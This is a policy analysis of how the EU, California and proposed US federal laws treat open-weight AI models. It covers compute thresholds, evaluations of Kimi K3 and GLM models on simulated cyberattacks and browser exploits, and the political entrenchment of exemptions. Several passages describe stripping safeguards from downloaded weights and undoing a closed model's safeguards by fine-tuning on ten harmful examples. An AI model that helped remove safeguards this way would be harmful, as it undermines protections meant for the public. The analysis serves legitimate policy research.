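The commerce official responsible for AI security would review the coverage thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Raising them would protect small developers as computing becomes cheaper and more of them pass 10^26 FLOP. Only Congress could extend the law to models that become dangerous with less compute. NTIA expected numerical thresholds to become outdated in this way, and gave the example of a Llama model with 8 billion weights that beat an older one with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

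The bill would also preempt, or override, state laws that impose new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. The sponsors want to avoid what Rep. Scott Peters, a supporter, called a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

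Uniform rules would help open developers, who cannot control which states people download their models in. But the FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules for more developers than it would regulate, because it defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as anyone who builds or owns a model, with no compute threshold. For example, an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is below both the federal and Californian thresholds. California can currently amend SB 53 to require the model's developer to publish safety test results. The bill would prevent this, and federal regulators could not lower their own threshold to cover the model. Although the bill contains no open-source exemption, these two restrictions would do more to entrench relief for mid-sized open models than most exemptions would.

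The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft by the same sponsors from June, went further than the FRONTIER Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said the draft would override parts of California's watermarking law, SB 942. The FRONTIER Act preempts only state laws on catastrophic risk, so it should not affect SB 942.

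### The Senate draft and the House bill promoting open models

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by 14 September.

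A power to block releases suits open weights better than a power to recall models, because it works before anyone has a copy, but its value would depend on which models it covers. Reuters reported that the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If "advanced" is defined only relative to the current leaders, an open model one generation behind might not be covered, even if it had the same dangerous capabilities as last year's closed models. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this, because a model would stay covered after better ones appeared.

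The House has also considered a bill with the opposite emphasis, Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote the use of qualifying American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Lawmakers advanced it by early September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times accuses its supporters of a double standard. The accusation has some merit, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded American model just as they can from a Chinese one. Official encouragement of open models could make later restrictions harder to justify to businesses that followed the advice, even though it does not exempt developers from any rules.

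### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their majorities take office in January, when bills the old Congress has not passed will expire. Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

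The change to preemption may matter most to open developers. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under that version, California could lower its compute threshold and cover more open models, but Commerce still could not lower the federal threshold unless Trahan changed that provision too. Open developers would have less certainty, and a mistake in the federal threshold would be easier to correct.

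Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in the House. His platform includes independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them. Another California Democrat, Ted Lieu, plans to promote an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The bill would revive the dispute over SB 1047's shutdown requirement unless it covers only copies that a company still controls.

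## Whether exempted models can reach dangerous capability

Open models lose most of their relief above a training compute threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP under California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act. These thresholds exclude dangerous models from the relief only if a model needs that much compute to become dangerous, and the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

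### Better training methods

Researchers regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computation, for example with more efficient architectures or cleaner data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

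If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10)/log(r) years. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical capability that needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, three times California's threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time until the capability drops below 10^26 | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
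| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 3.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |

If a capability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today, the second column shows how long it would take for that requirement to fall to the EU's threshold. The true rate could also lie outside this range, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using models released up to 2023. The compute needed to train a model that is skilled at writing malicious code may fall faster or more slowly.

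Comparing two real models gives a rough check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and estimates how much compute went into each model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, scored 133 and took about 3.3 × 10^24. The compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen more than sixfold in 21 months, or by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Under the EU's compute threshold, officials would have presumed systemic risk for GPT-4 but not for DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 scored higher.

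A later comparison is harder to interpret. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with about 6.6 × 10^25. An elevenfold reduction in compute in under six months would mean more than a hundredfold a year, which is implausibly fast for improvements in training methods. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and Moonshot may have benefited from tuning its model to public benchmarks or training it on other models' outputs. The problem for the law is the same whatever the cause, because a freely downloadable model came close to a leading closed one with little more than half the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

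Scarce chips may push open developers to train more efficiently. Moonshot's president said the company could not simply scale up its compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, but it is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found.

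### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation lets a model acquire a stronger model's abilities without repeating the work that produced them. It also happens between companies that publish weights. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary published after the model's launch, argues that Moonshot distilled K3 partly from Anthropic's Claude models, but that distillation is far from the whole explanation for K3's performance.

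When a model is trained on text that another model wrote, an estimate of compute based on its size and training text leaves out the compute used to train the other model. Outsiders often can't tell how much distillation a developer did. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, which examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, found that developers rarely disclose distillation in any standard way.

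Distillation may also copy a stronger model's gaps. K3 is weaker at writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) than its general coding results suggest. One hypothesis in the commentary is that Anthropic's Fable refuses such tasks, so a model trained on its answers would get few good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation. This is unconfirmed, but if it is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

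### Compute spent when a model runs

The thresholds count only the compute used to train a model, but users can improve its results later by letting it reason for longer or try again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed the attack in one of ten runs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Ten runs are too few for an exact estimate of its success rate, but if each run had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 runs would give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

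Extra runs are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at this kind of attack costs about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

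Repeated attempts do not help with a step the model can never do, and in a well-defended network each failure might alert somebody. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open model then available and measured the time since the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. This standard is generous to open models, and the gap would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

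Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that evaluators often test open models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

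The gap in cyberattack skills matters more for catastrophic risk. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others to an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 performed like a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been among the best at cyberattacks. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

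In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models seem to have gained ground, but not all other evaluations agree. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that CAISI placed the model about eight months behind across several subjects. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored level with a closed model only 3.4 months older on a commercial index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent cyber figure, from October, which is a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2.

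Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. NTIA wanted to measure a similar "runway" in 2024. But the average is a poor guide to any particular jump in ability. AISI observed unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

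The lag also makes the case for compute thresholds stronger than it looks from the efficiency figures alone. The first model with a new ability will usually come from a company that spends heavily on training, so it will probably be above the threshold and somebody will have to assess it. Models below the threshold will gain the ability later, and if governments and software companies use the intervening months well, those models may do much less harm than the first one could have done.

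### What the strongest open models can do

K3 is the best-tested example. It was tested on a simulated network attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. The evaluators concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

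They also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but much of that credit is for early stages such as making the program crash. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best models reached for about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

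A result from October is more worrying because it involves software that people use. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker needs only one click from each victim. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the result does not show that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws by itself. Browser makers could also respond by shipping updates sooner.

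Whether this is a "dangerous capability" depends on whose threshold is used. K3 and GLM-5.3 have not come close to demonstrating the catastrophic harms that SB 1047 and SB 53 were written to prevent, but they are much closer to the level at which American companies already filter requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same browser flaws with their system-level safeguards switched off, and they earned 38% and 41% of the credit. The public can use those two models only with the safeguards on, whereas anyone with K3's weights can remove its safeguards.

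There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The commentary on K3 criticizes the lack of routine testing of open models' biological abilities. Lawmakers know little about the biological risk from the models they have exempted from duties, although many people worry about this risk more than hacking.

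### Reasons to doubt the danger

The best experiment on biological misuse found that access to AI models had little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

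The trial is good evidence against the claim that a chatbot in 2025 could turn an untrained person into a capable virologist. The models' good answers to written questions did not lead to success in the lab. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and it did not test people with laboratory training, who may be the more realistic threat. It also used models from mid-2025. Since open models trail by less than a year, the result probably applies to those of early 2026, such as Kimi K2.5, but it is much weaker evidence about K3 or its successors.

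Defenders of open models also argue that the marginal risk of a release is small. This is partly true of K3 on the simulated network, because four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, some of them in most of their attempts. But customers of those models have to get past filters and may lose access, so the more relevant comparison is with other downloadable models. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. How much that adds to real crime is unknown.

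*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model on ten harmful examples, through the company's own service and for less than $0.20, undermined the model's safeguards. Restricting downloads would leave that weakness in place. Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive users to foreign services and unofficial copies, where nobody can see what they do.

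Both points have merit, but the developer of a closed model can inspect fine-tuning requests or shut the service down. Users also can't switch to another model unless a comparable one exists. If a government restricts an ordinary open model, they will find a substitute within minutes. But the first open model to give real help with a biological weapon would have no open substitute, so holding it back could make a difference until another developer matched it.

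Open models can also be used for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which also reports that Cisco has published open models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's experience shows that open models can be useful in an emergency, but the company is technically sophisticated, so its experience doesn't show whether hospitals and small businesses would gain as much as their attackers.

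Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against treating this as proof of safety. The commentary on K3 predicted mostly modest trouble from its release, with about a 10% chance that people would come to regret it and about a 2% chance that it was a serious mistake. These are one writer's guesses, but they illustrate how someone can consider a release probably harmless and still want a rule for the next one.

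### Which open models the lines cover

Moonshot's own figures nearly determine whether K3 passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. The rule of six operations per weight per token applies to the weights in use, so K3 passed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model, gives a figure of 15.5 trillion tokens. Training K3 on the same amount would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

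Moonshot probably trained K3 on more text than K2. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Kimi K2.5 is about twice its estimate for K2, which implies that K2.5 was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens if the two models are the same size. Training K3 on that many tokens would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. To reach California's threshold, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2, which is unlikely.

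The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates, except for K3. "Paperwork" means the documentation and EU representative that the open-source exemption waives.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B (July 2025), gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 | 4.2 to 5.8 × 10^24 | Exempt from paperwork if the licence qualifies; no systemic-risk duties | Not covered |
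| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10^24 | Probably owes paperwork, because its licence restricts use; no systemic-risk duties | Not covered |
| Kimi K3 | Probably 1 to 2 × 10^25 | Probably covered in full | Probably not covered |
| GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Not classified | Depends on compute and licence | Depends on compute |

Moonshot would probably have to do the paperwork for K3 even if the model were below the EU's compute threshold, because its licence would rule out the open-source exemption. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the licence is a custom one that puts conditions on some commercial hosts. The uncertainty about K3's compute therefore matters mainly for whether Moonshot must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The commentary on K3 presumes that the company will not comply in practice, and that the EU will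 not do anything about it for now.

Test scores don't show whether the models in the last row, including GLM-5.3, which wrote the Firefox exploits, are above the EU and California thresholds. That depends on how many weights each model uses per token and how many tokens it was trained on. For example, a model that uses 40 billion weights per token would cross the EU's threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens and California's at about 420 trillion. GLM-5.3 could be on either side of the EU's threshold, but this wouldn't affect how well its exploits work.

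The second premise is therefore partly true. Open models below the EU's threshold have matched closed models that were well above it, and the best open models, whether above or below it, can now do real damage to weakly protected computers. No public test has shown that an open model could help cause a catastrophe on the scale the laws describe. California's threshold gives less protection against that possibility than the EU's, since even GPT-5 fell below California's by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

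## What makes a legal exemption hard to narrow

Open models trained below the legal thresholds can already damage weakly protected computers. This would matter less if lawmakers could tighten the rules within weeks. The third premise of the argument for settling terms early is that they can't, because an exemption is hard to withdraw once developers have it. Lawyers and political scientists have studied the same problem in other areas of law, and their work helps test the premise.

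### Entrenchment and mere persistence

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015) define entrenchment broadly as political change having become "more difficult than it otherwise would (or should) be". This definition needs a baseline, and they identify two in common use. Under the first, a rule is entrenched if it survives even though a current majority would change it. Under the second, it is entrenched if it is harder to remove than it was to create. A statute that passes by a simple majority but requires a two-thirds majority for repeal meets both tests.

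Whether the EU's exemption counts as hard to remove depends on what it is compared with. Legislators can remove it through the same procedure they used to adopt it, so legally it is no harder to remove than it was to create. But it is harder to remove than a law that a parliamentary majority could change alone, because changing the AI Act also requires the agreement of member states' governments. The exemption could therefore outlast its support in the European Parliament.

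Formal entrenchment works through legal rules about how law can be changed. The proposed FRONTIER Act contains a mild version, because it would let officials raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them. Functional entrenchment works through politics and money, without any legal barrier. In an example Levinson and Sachs borrow, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park but cannot pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature would be free to readmit cyclists, but it would have to pay for new paths.

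Both kinds of entrenchment differ from lasting popularity. Laws against murder have lasted for centuries, but Levinson and Sachs would not call them entrenched, because most people still agree with them. Their main example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American public pension programme. On the usual account, a majority might not enact it again in its present form, but pensioners are organised well enough to protect it. Levinson and Sachs concede that the programme may simply be popular.

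People can also come to like a rule because they have lived under it. Levinson and Sachs do not count this as entrenchment in their working definition, which takes voters' preferences as given. If Europeans keep the exemption because experience has taught them that lightly regulated open models serve them well, it is not entrenched by that definition. The exemption's age is therefore not enough to show that it is entrenched.

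Entrenchment can happen without anyone planning it. In *Entrenchment*, the sociologist Starr (2019) distinguishes strategic entrenchment, in which people deliberately try to make a change irreversible, from lock-in, in which an arrangement persists because changing it would be expensive or disruptive. He also told DiMaggio, in *Democracy's Long Game*, that an arrangement can look entrenched only because no determined opponent has tried to undo it. The 2026 amendments left the EU's exemption for general-purpose models intact, but that is weak evidence of entrenchment unless someone seriously tried to narrow it.

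### How relief could become harder to withdraw

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a bill, such as a committee, a second chamber or a president's signature. Suppose a bill to narrow an exemption must pass four veto points and has a 70% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the bill has only a 24% chance of becoming law, even though it is likely to pass each stage. An exemption that legislators once agreed on can therefore survive years of disagreement. A proposal that has majority support but repeatedly fails at the same stage would show this mechanism at work. California's SB 1000 met no such obstacle and removed a threshold within two months of the threshold taking effect.

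Even without many veto points, a small group with a lot to lose can defeat a large group whose members each lose a little. Imagine an exemption that saves 50 companies $200,000 a year each and exposes 10 million people to an extra risk worth $2 a year each. The public loses $20 million a year and the companies gain only $10 million, but hardly anyone has a reason to write a letter over $2, while each company has a reason to pay for lobbying.

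Relief can also create the group that defends it. According to Levinson and Sachs, older Americans were not a powerful constituency before Social Security gave them money and a reason to organise. Political scientists call this policy feedback. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes it as programmes altering the political arena in which policymaking takes place. Evidence that an AI exemption had this effect would be new groups forming to defend it, or existing groups growing richer because of it. GitHub, Hugging Face and their allies are not examples, since they were already campaigning in 2023, before the EU had adopted its exemption. The American industry letters of 2026 defended open release, but they are not good evidence either, because the federal government had hardly any duties to exempt developers from.

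The political scientist Paul Pierson connects several of these effects to what economists call increasing returns. A product with a small early lead can become almost impossible to displace if rivals are expensive to set up, people learn to use it well, and it is more valuable when others use it. The layout of the typewriter keyboard is the usual example. Levinson and Sachs summarise his argument that policies can also be expensive to set up, that people make investments around them that they cannot transfer to a different policy, and that no group can do better by abandoning the arrangement while everyone else keeps to it.

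An open developer might make such an investment by replacing a custom licence with Apache 2.0 to qualify for the EU exemption, or by promising customers prices that assume it will never have to write the documentation. Narrowing the exemption would then cause the developer a loss it would not have faced if the EU had never granted the exemption. Researchers could look for a rise in licence changes after August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began. They could also look for training runs clustered just below 10^25 FLOP, though these would show reliance on the systemic-risk threshold, which also benefits closed developers.

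Relying on open models is different from relying on the exemption. A hospital that runs a downloaded model relies on having the weights. If the EU began to require test results from the developers of future models, the hospital would keep its copy and might not notice the change. The exemption would matter to it only if the extra duty led its supplier to stop publishing new models. The many businesses that build on open weights therefore protect the exemption less than one might expect, although their trade associations may not make this distinction when they lobby.

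An exemption can also gain support when other jurisdictions copy it. Drafters like wording that lawyers already understand, and if ten jurisdictions used the EU's test for a free and open-source licence, a developer could plan its releases around one rule. A legislature that then narrowed its own version would make its law differ from the others and would hear complaints about fragmentation. Signs of copying would be later laws that use the same wording, or drafters who cite the earlier law. There is little of either so far. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no open-source exemption, and California's licence-based exemption for operating systems grew out of a dispute about Linux.

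An exemption can also shift the burden of proof. Open developers first have to explain why they deserve relief, but once the exemption exists, people who want to narrow it have to show that it does harm. The EU's exemption covers the documentation of evaluation results, so an official could need test results to justify a rule that requires them, unless the Commission used its own powers to investigate.

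One sign of this mechanism would be officials demanding proof of harm before tightening an exemption but no proof of benefit before keeping it. But officials can make the same demand where no exemption exists. In 2024, NTIA asked for significant evidence of risk before any restriction, even though there was no federal rule for open models to be exempt from.

### How often American laws change

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that federal programmes were commonly restructured or terminated, contrary to the common claim that government programmes are immortal. The study covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were most at risk when the partisan make-up of Congress differed substantially from that of the Congress that created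 them, and terminations rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said the study found that a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of changing or dying in each year of its first decade. If that rate stays constant, 34% to 40% of programmes change or die within ten years, but only 12% to 14% within three.

The three-year figure is more relevant to open models. A rule with roughly an 87% chance of lasting unchanged for three years is far from permanent, but it could easily still be in place when a dangerous model appears. The comparison is rough because the rate describes spending programmes, which Congress has to fund regularly. The rate also counts many kinds of restructuring, so a deliberate narrowing would be less likely.

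Outright repeal of important laws is much rarer. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* lists 89 major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012, or about two every three years. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead compiled the list from newspapers and reference works. In *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (LegBranch, 2015), Ragusa writes that repeals were most likely when a party won power after a long time in the minority and its members were ideologically united. These conditions reinforced each other. For 1995, when Republicans took control of Congress, the model predicted that a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would raise the probability of repeal by 208%.

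Ragusa and Birkhead also found that repeals became less likely as the House and Senate moved further apart politically, as one would expect if veto points matter. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed. Many tax laws grant relief to particular groups, so having grateful beneficiaries does not guarantee that a law will survive.

How legislators reach agreement may also affect how long a law lasts, but studies differ on how. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied significant American laws and found that those made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. She found that the most durable had been deliberated at length, and she argues that compromise helps laws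 last.

Maltzman and Shipan's result and Whyman's could both be right, because Congress can amend a law and keep most of its provisions. The EU exemption came out of a long negotiation among institutions that disagreed, so the first result suggests that it is fragile and the second that it is durable.

None of these studies can easily separate an entrenched law from a popular one. *How long do policy changes matter* describes a design that separates them better, using US state referendums since 1900 in which the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely passed had almost the same support as those that barely failed. If law followed public opinion alone, policies in the two groups should eventually have become about equally likely to be in force.

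Just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Passing was a large advantage in itself. Much of the gap closed in the first few years or decades, as states adopted many of the defeated policies, and the rest closed much more slowly.

This is the best evidence here for the third premise, because it compares like with like. But it does not show why the winning policies lasted. Some may have lasted because voters grew to like them, which Levinson and Sachs would not count as entrenchment. The evidence also comes from policies put to a popular vote in American states, so it may apply less well to Article 53 of the EU AI Act, about which few voters will ever have an opinion.

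### Two slow cases and two fast ones

Four American examples of relief from regulation or liability had very different outcomes. Only the supplements law is close to an exemption in the strict sense. The others are a set of lighter rules for existing products, an immunity from lawsuits and a gap in the law.

| Relief | Whom it spared | Later tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Makers of about 62,000 chemicals already in use, who did not have to show that they were safe | Congress required the government to review existing chemicals in 2016 |
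| Dietary supplements law, 1994 | Makers of supplements, who can sell them without government approval | Makers have had to report serious harm since a 2006 law, but the main relief remains |
| Section 230, 1996 | Websites, which are not liable for most of what their users post | Congress removed some of the protection in cases of sex trafficking and prostitution in 2018 |
| Rules on dangerous pathogens before the 2001 anthrax letters | Laboratories that kept listed pathogens but did not ship or receive them, which had no duty to register | Congress restricted who could handle them in October 2001 and required registration in June 2002 |

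The burden of proof was most obstructive in the chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, but it often could not show this without the tests. When the agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. Congress did not rewrite the law until 2016. By then many states were regulating chemicals themselves, and the main industry association supported reform, partly because it wanted uniform federal rules. AI companies that dislike differing state laws could likewise come to accept a stricter federal law.

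The burden of proof also favours supplement makers, since the Food and Drug Administration must show that a product is unsafe before it can remove it. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004, the year after a professional baseball player who had taken it died. Supplement makers are well organised, and health food shops had urged their customers to write to Congress in support of the 1994 law. But millions of people want to buy supplements without a prescription, and the law may have lasted largely because they like it. If so, it is a weaker example of entrenchment than it first appears.

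Congress took 22 years to narrow Section 230, but it acted within 15 months of a Senate investigation's report in January 2017 that Backpage, a classified advertising site, had knowingly helped people advertise children for sex. Only two senators voted against the change. The victims could testify, the target was unpopular, and the change removed only a small part of the immunity. Some large internet companies dropped their opposition after the bill's wording changed. Federal authorities seized the site under existing law a few days before the president signed the bill.

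Pathogen laboratories lost their freedom even faster. The anthrax letters killed five people, and Congress passed the first restrictions less than six weeks after the first letter was mailed. The researchers who worked with dangerous pathogens were a small group with no mass-market product or large public following, and few politicians wanted to defend unregistered stocks of anthrax during a national emergency.

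Exemptions were thus narrowed quickly when the public could see the harm and identify its victims, and when opponents were weak or divided. In the slow cases, the harm was scattered or delayed, regulators had to prove it product by product, and the industry had reasons to resist. A catastrophe involving an open model would probably resemble the anthrax case politically, and lawmakers might act within weeks.

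In 2001, though, officials could still find the laboratories that held anthrax and control the remaining stocks, which they could not do with model weights that people had already downloaded. Rules written in haste can also miss the cause of the problem. The FBI later concluded that a microbiologist at an army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, and he would probably have qualified for access under the new rules too.

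These cases cannot show how often exemptions become entrenched, because they are well known for having been slow or fast. Adding other examples could make narrowing look either hopeless or easy. The US export exemption for published encryption software has lasted more than two decades, but Congress repealed a major expansion of health insurance for older Americans in 1989, a year after passing it, according to Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*. No disaster prompted that repeal. Many older people objected to paying higher taxes for the new benefits, and their ability to organise helped end the programme.

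Patashnik similarly argues that people call programmes immortal because they notice Social Security and forget the dull ones that ended. A fair sample would follow every exemption that a legislature created in a given period, including those it removed without anyone noticing. The four cases also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. They are more useful for suggesting what to watch in AI law than for predicting what will happen.

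### Looking for reliance on Hugging Face

If developers have arranged their work around the EU's exemption, signs of this might appear where they publish models. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, for explicit references to the Act. They collected material from public repositories of models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The material included about 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe each project), a million discussions and over 70 million notes on file changes.

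The search covered four terms, including the Act's name and its official number. Two people independently read and categorized every match, and they agreed 96% of the time. Many matches had nothing to do with the law. For example, the search term "AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language spoken in the Solomon Islands.

Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act in a relevant way. More than 1,100 of these made short statements about compliance or responsibility, for example that the project complied or that users had to make sure their own use was lawful. Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Some of their owners argued that they were not providers of general-purpose models, and others argued that nobody had certified them. One treated the Commission's non-binding indicator of 10^23 FLOP as a threshold in the Act itself.

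The discussions include one clear case of a developer changing its plans. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image models, said they had retired the models partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. This is evidence that the Act affects open releases, but a developer who relied on the exemption would have had a reason to keep publishing models rather than withdraw them.

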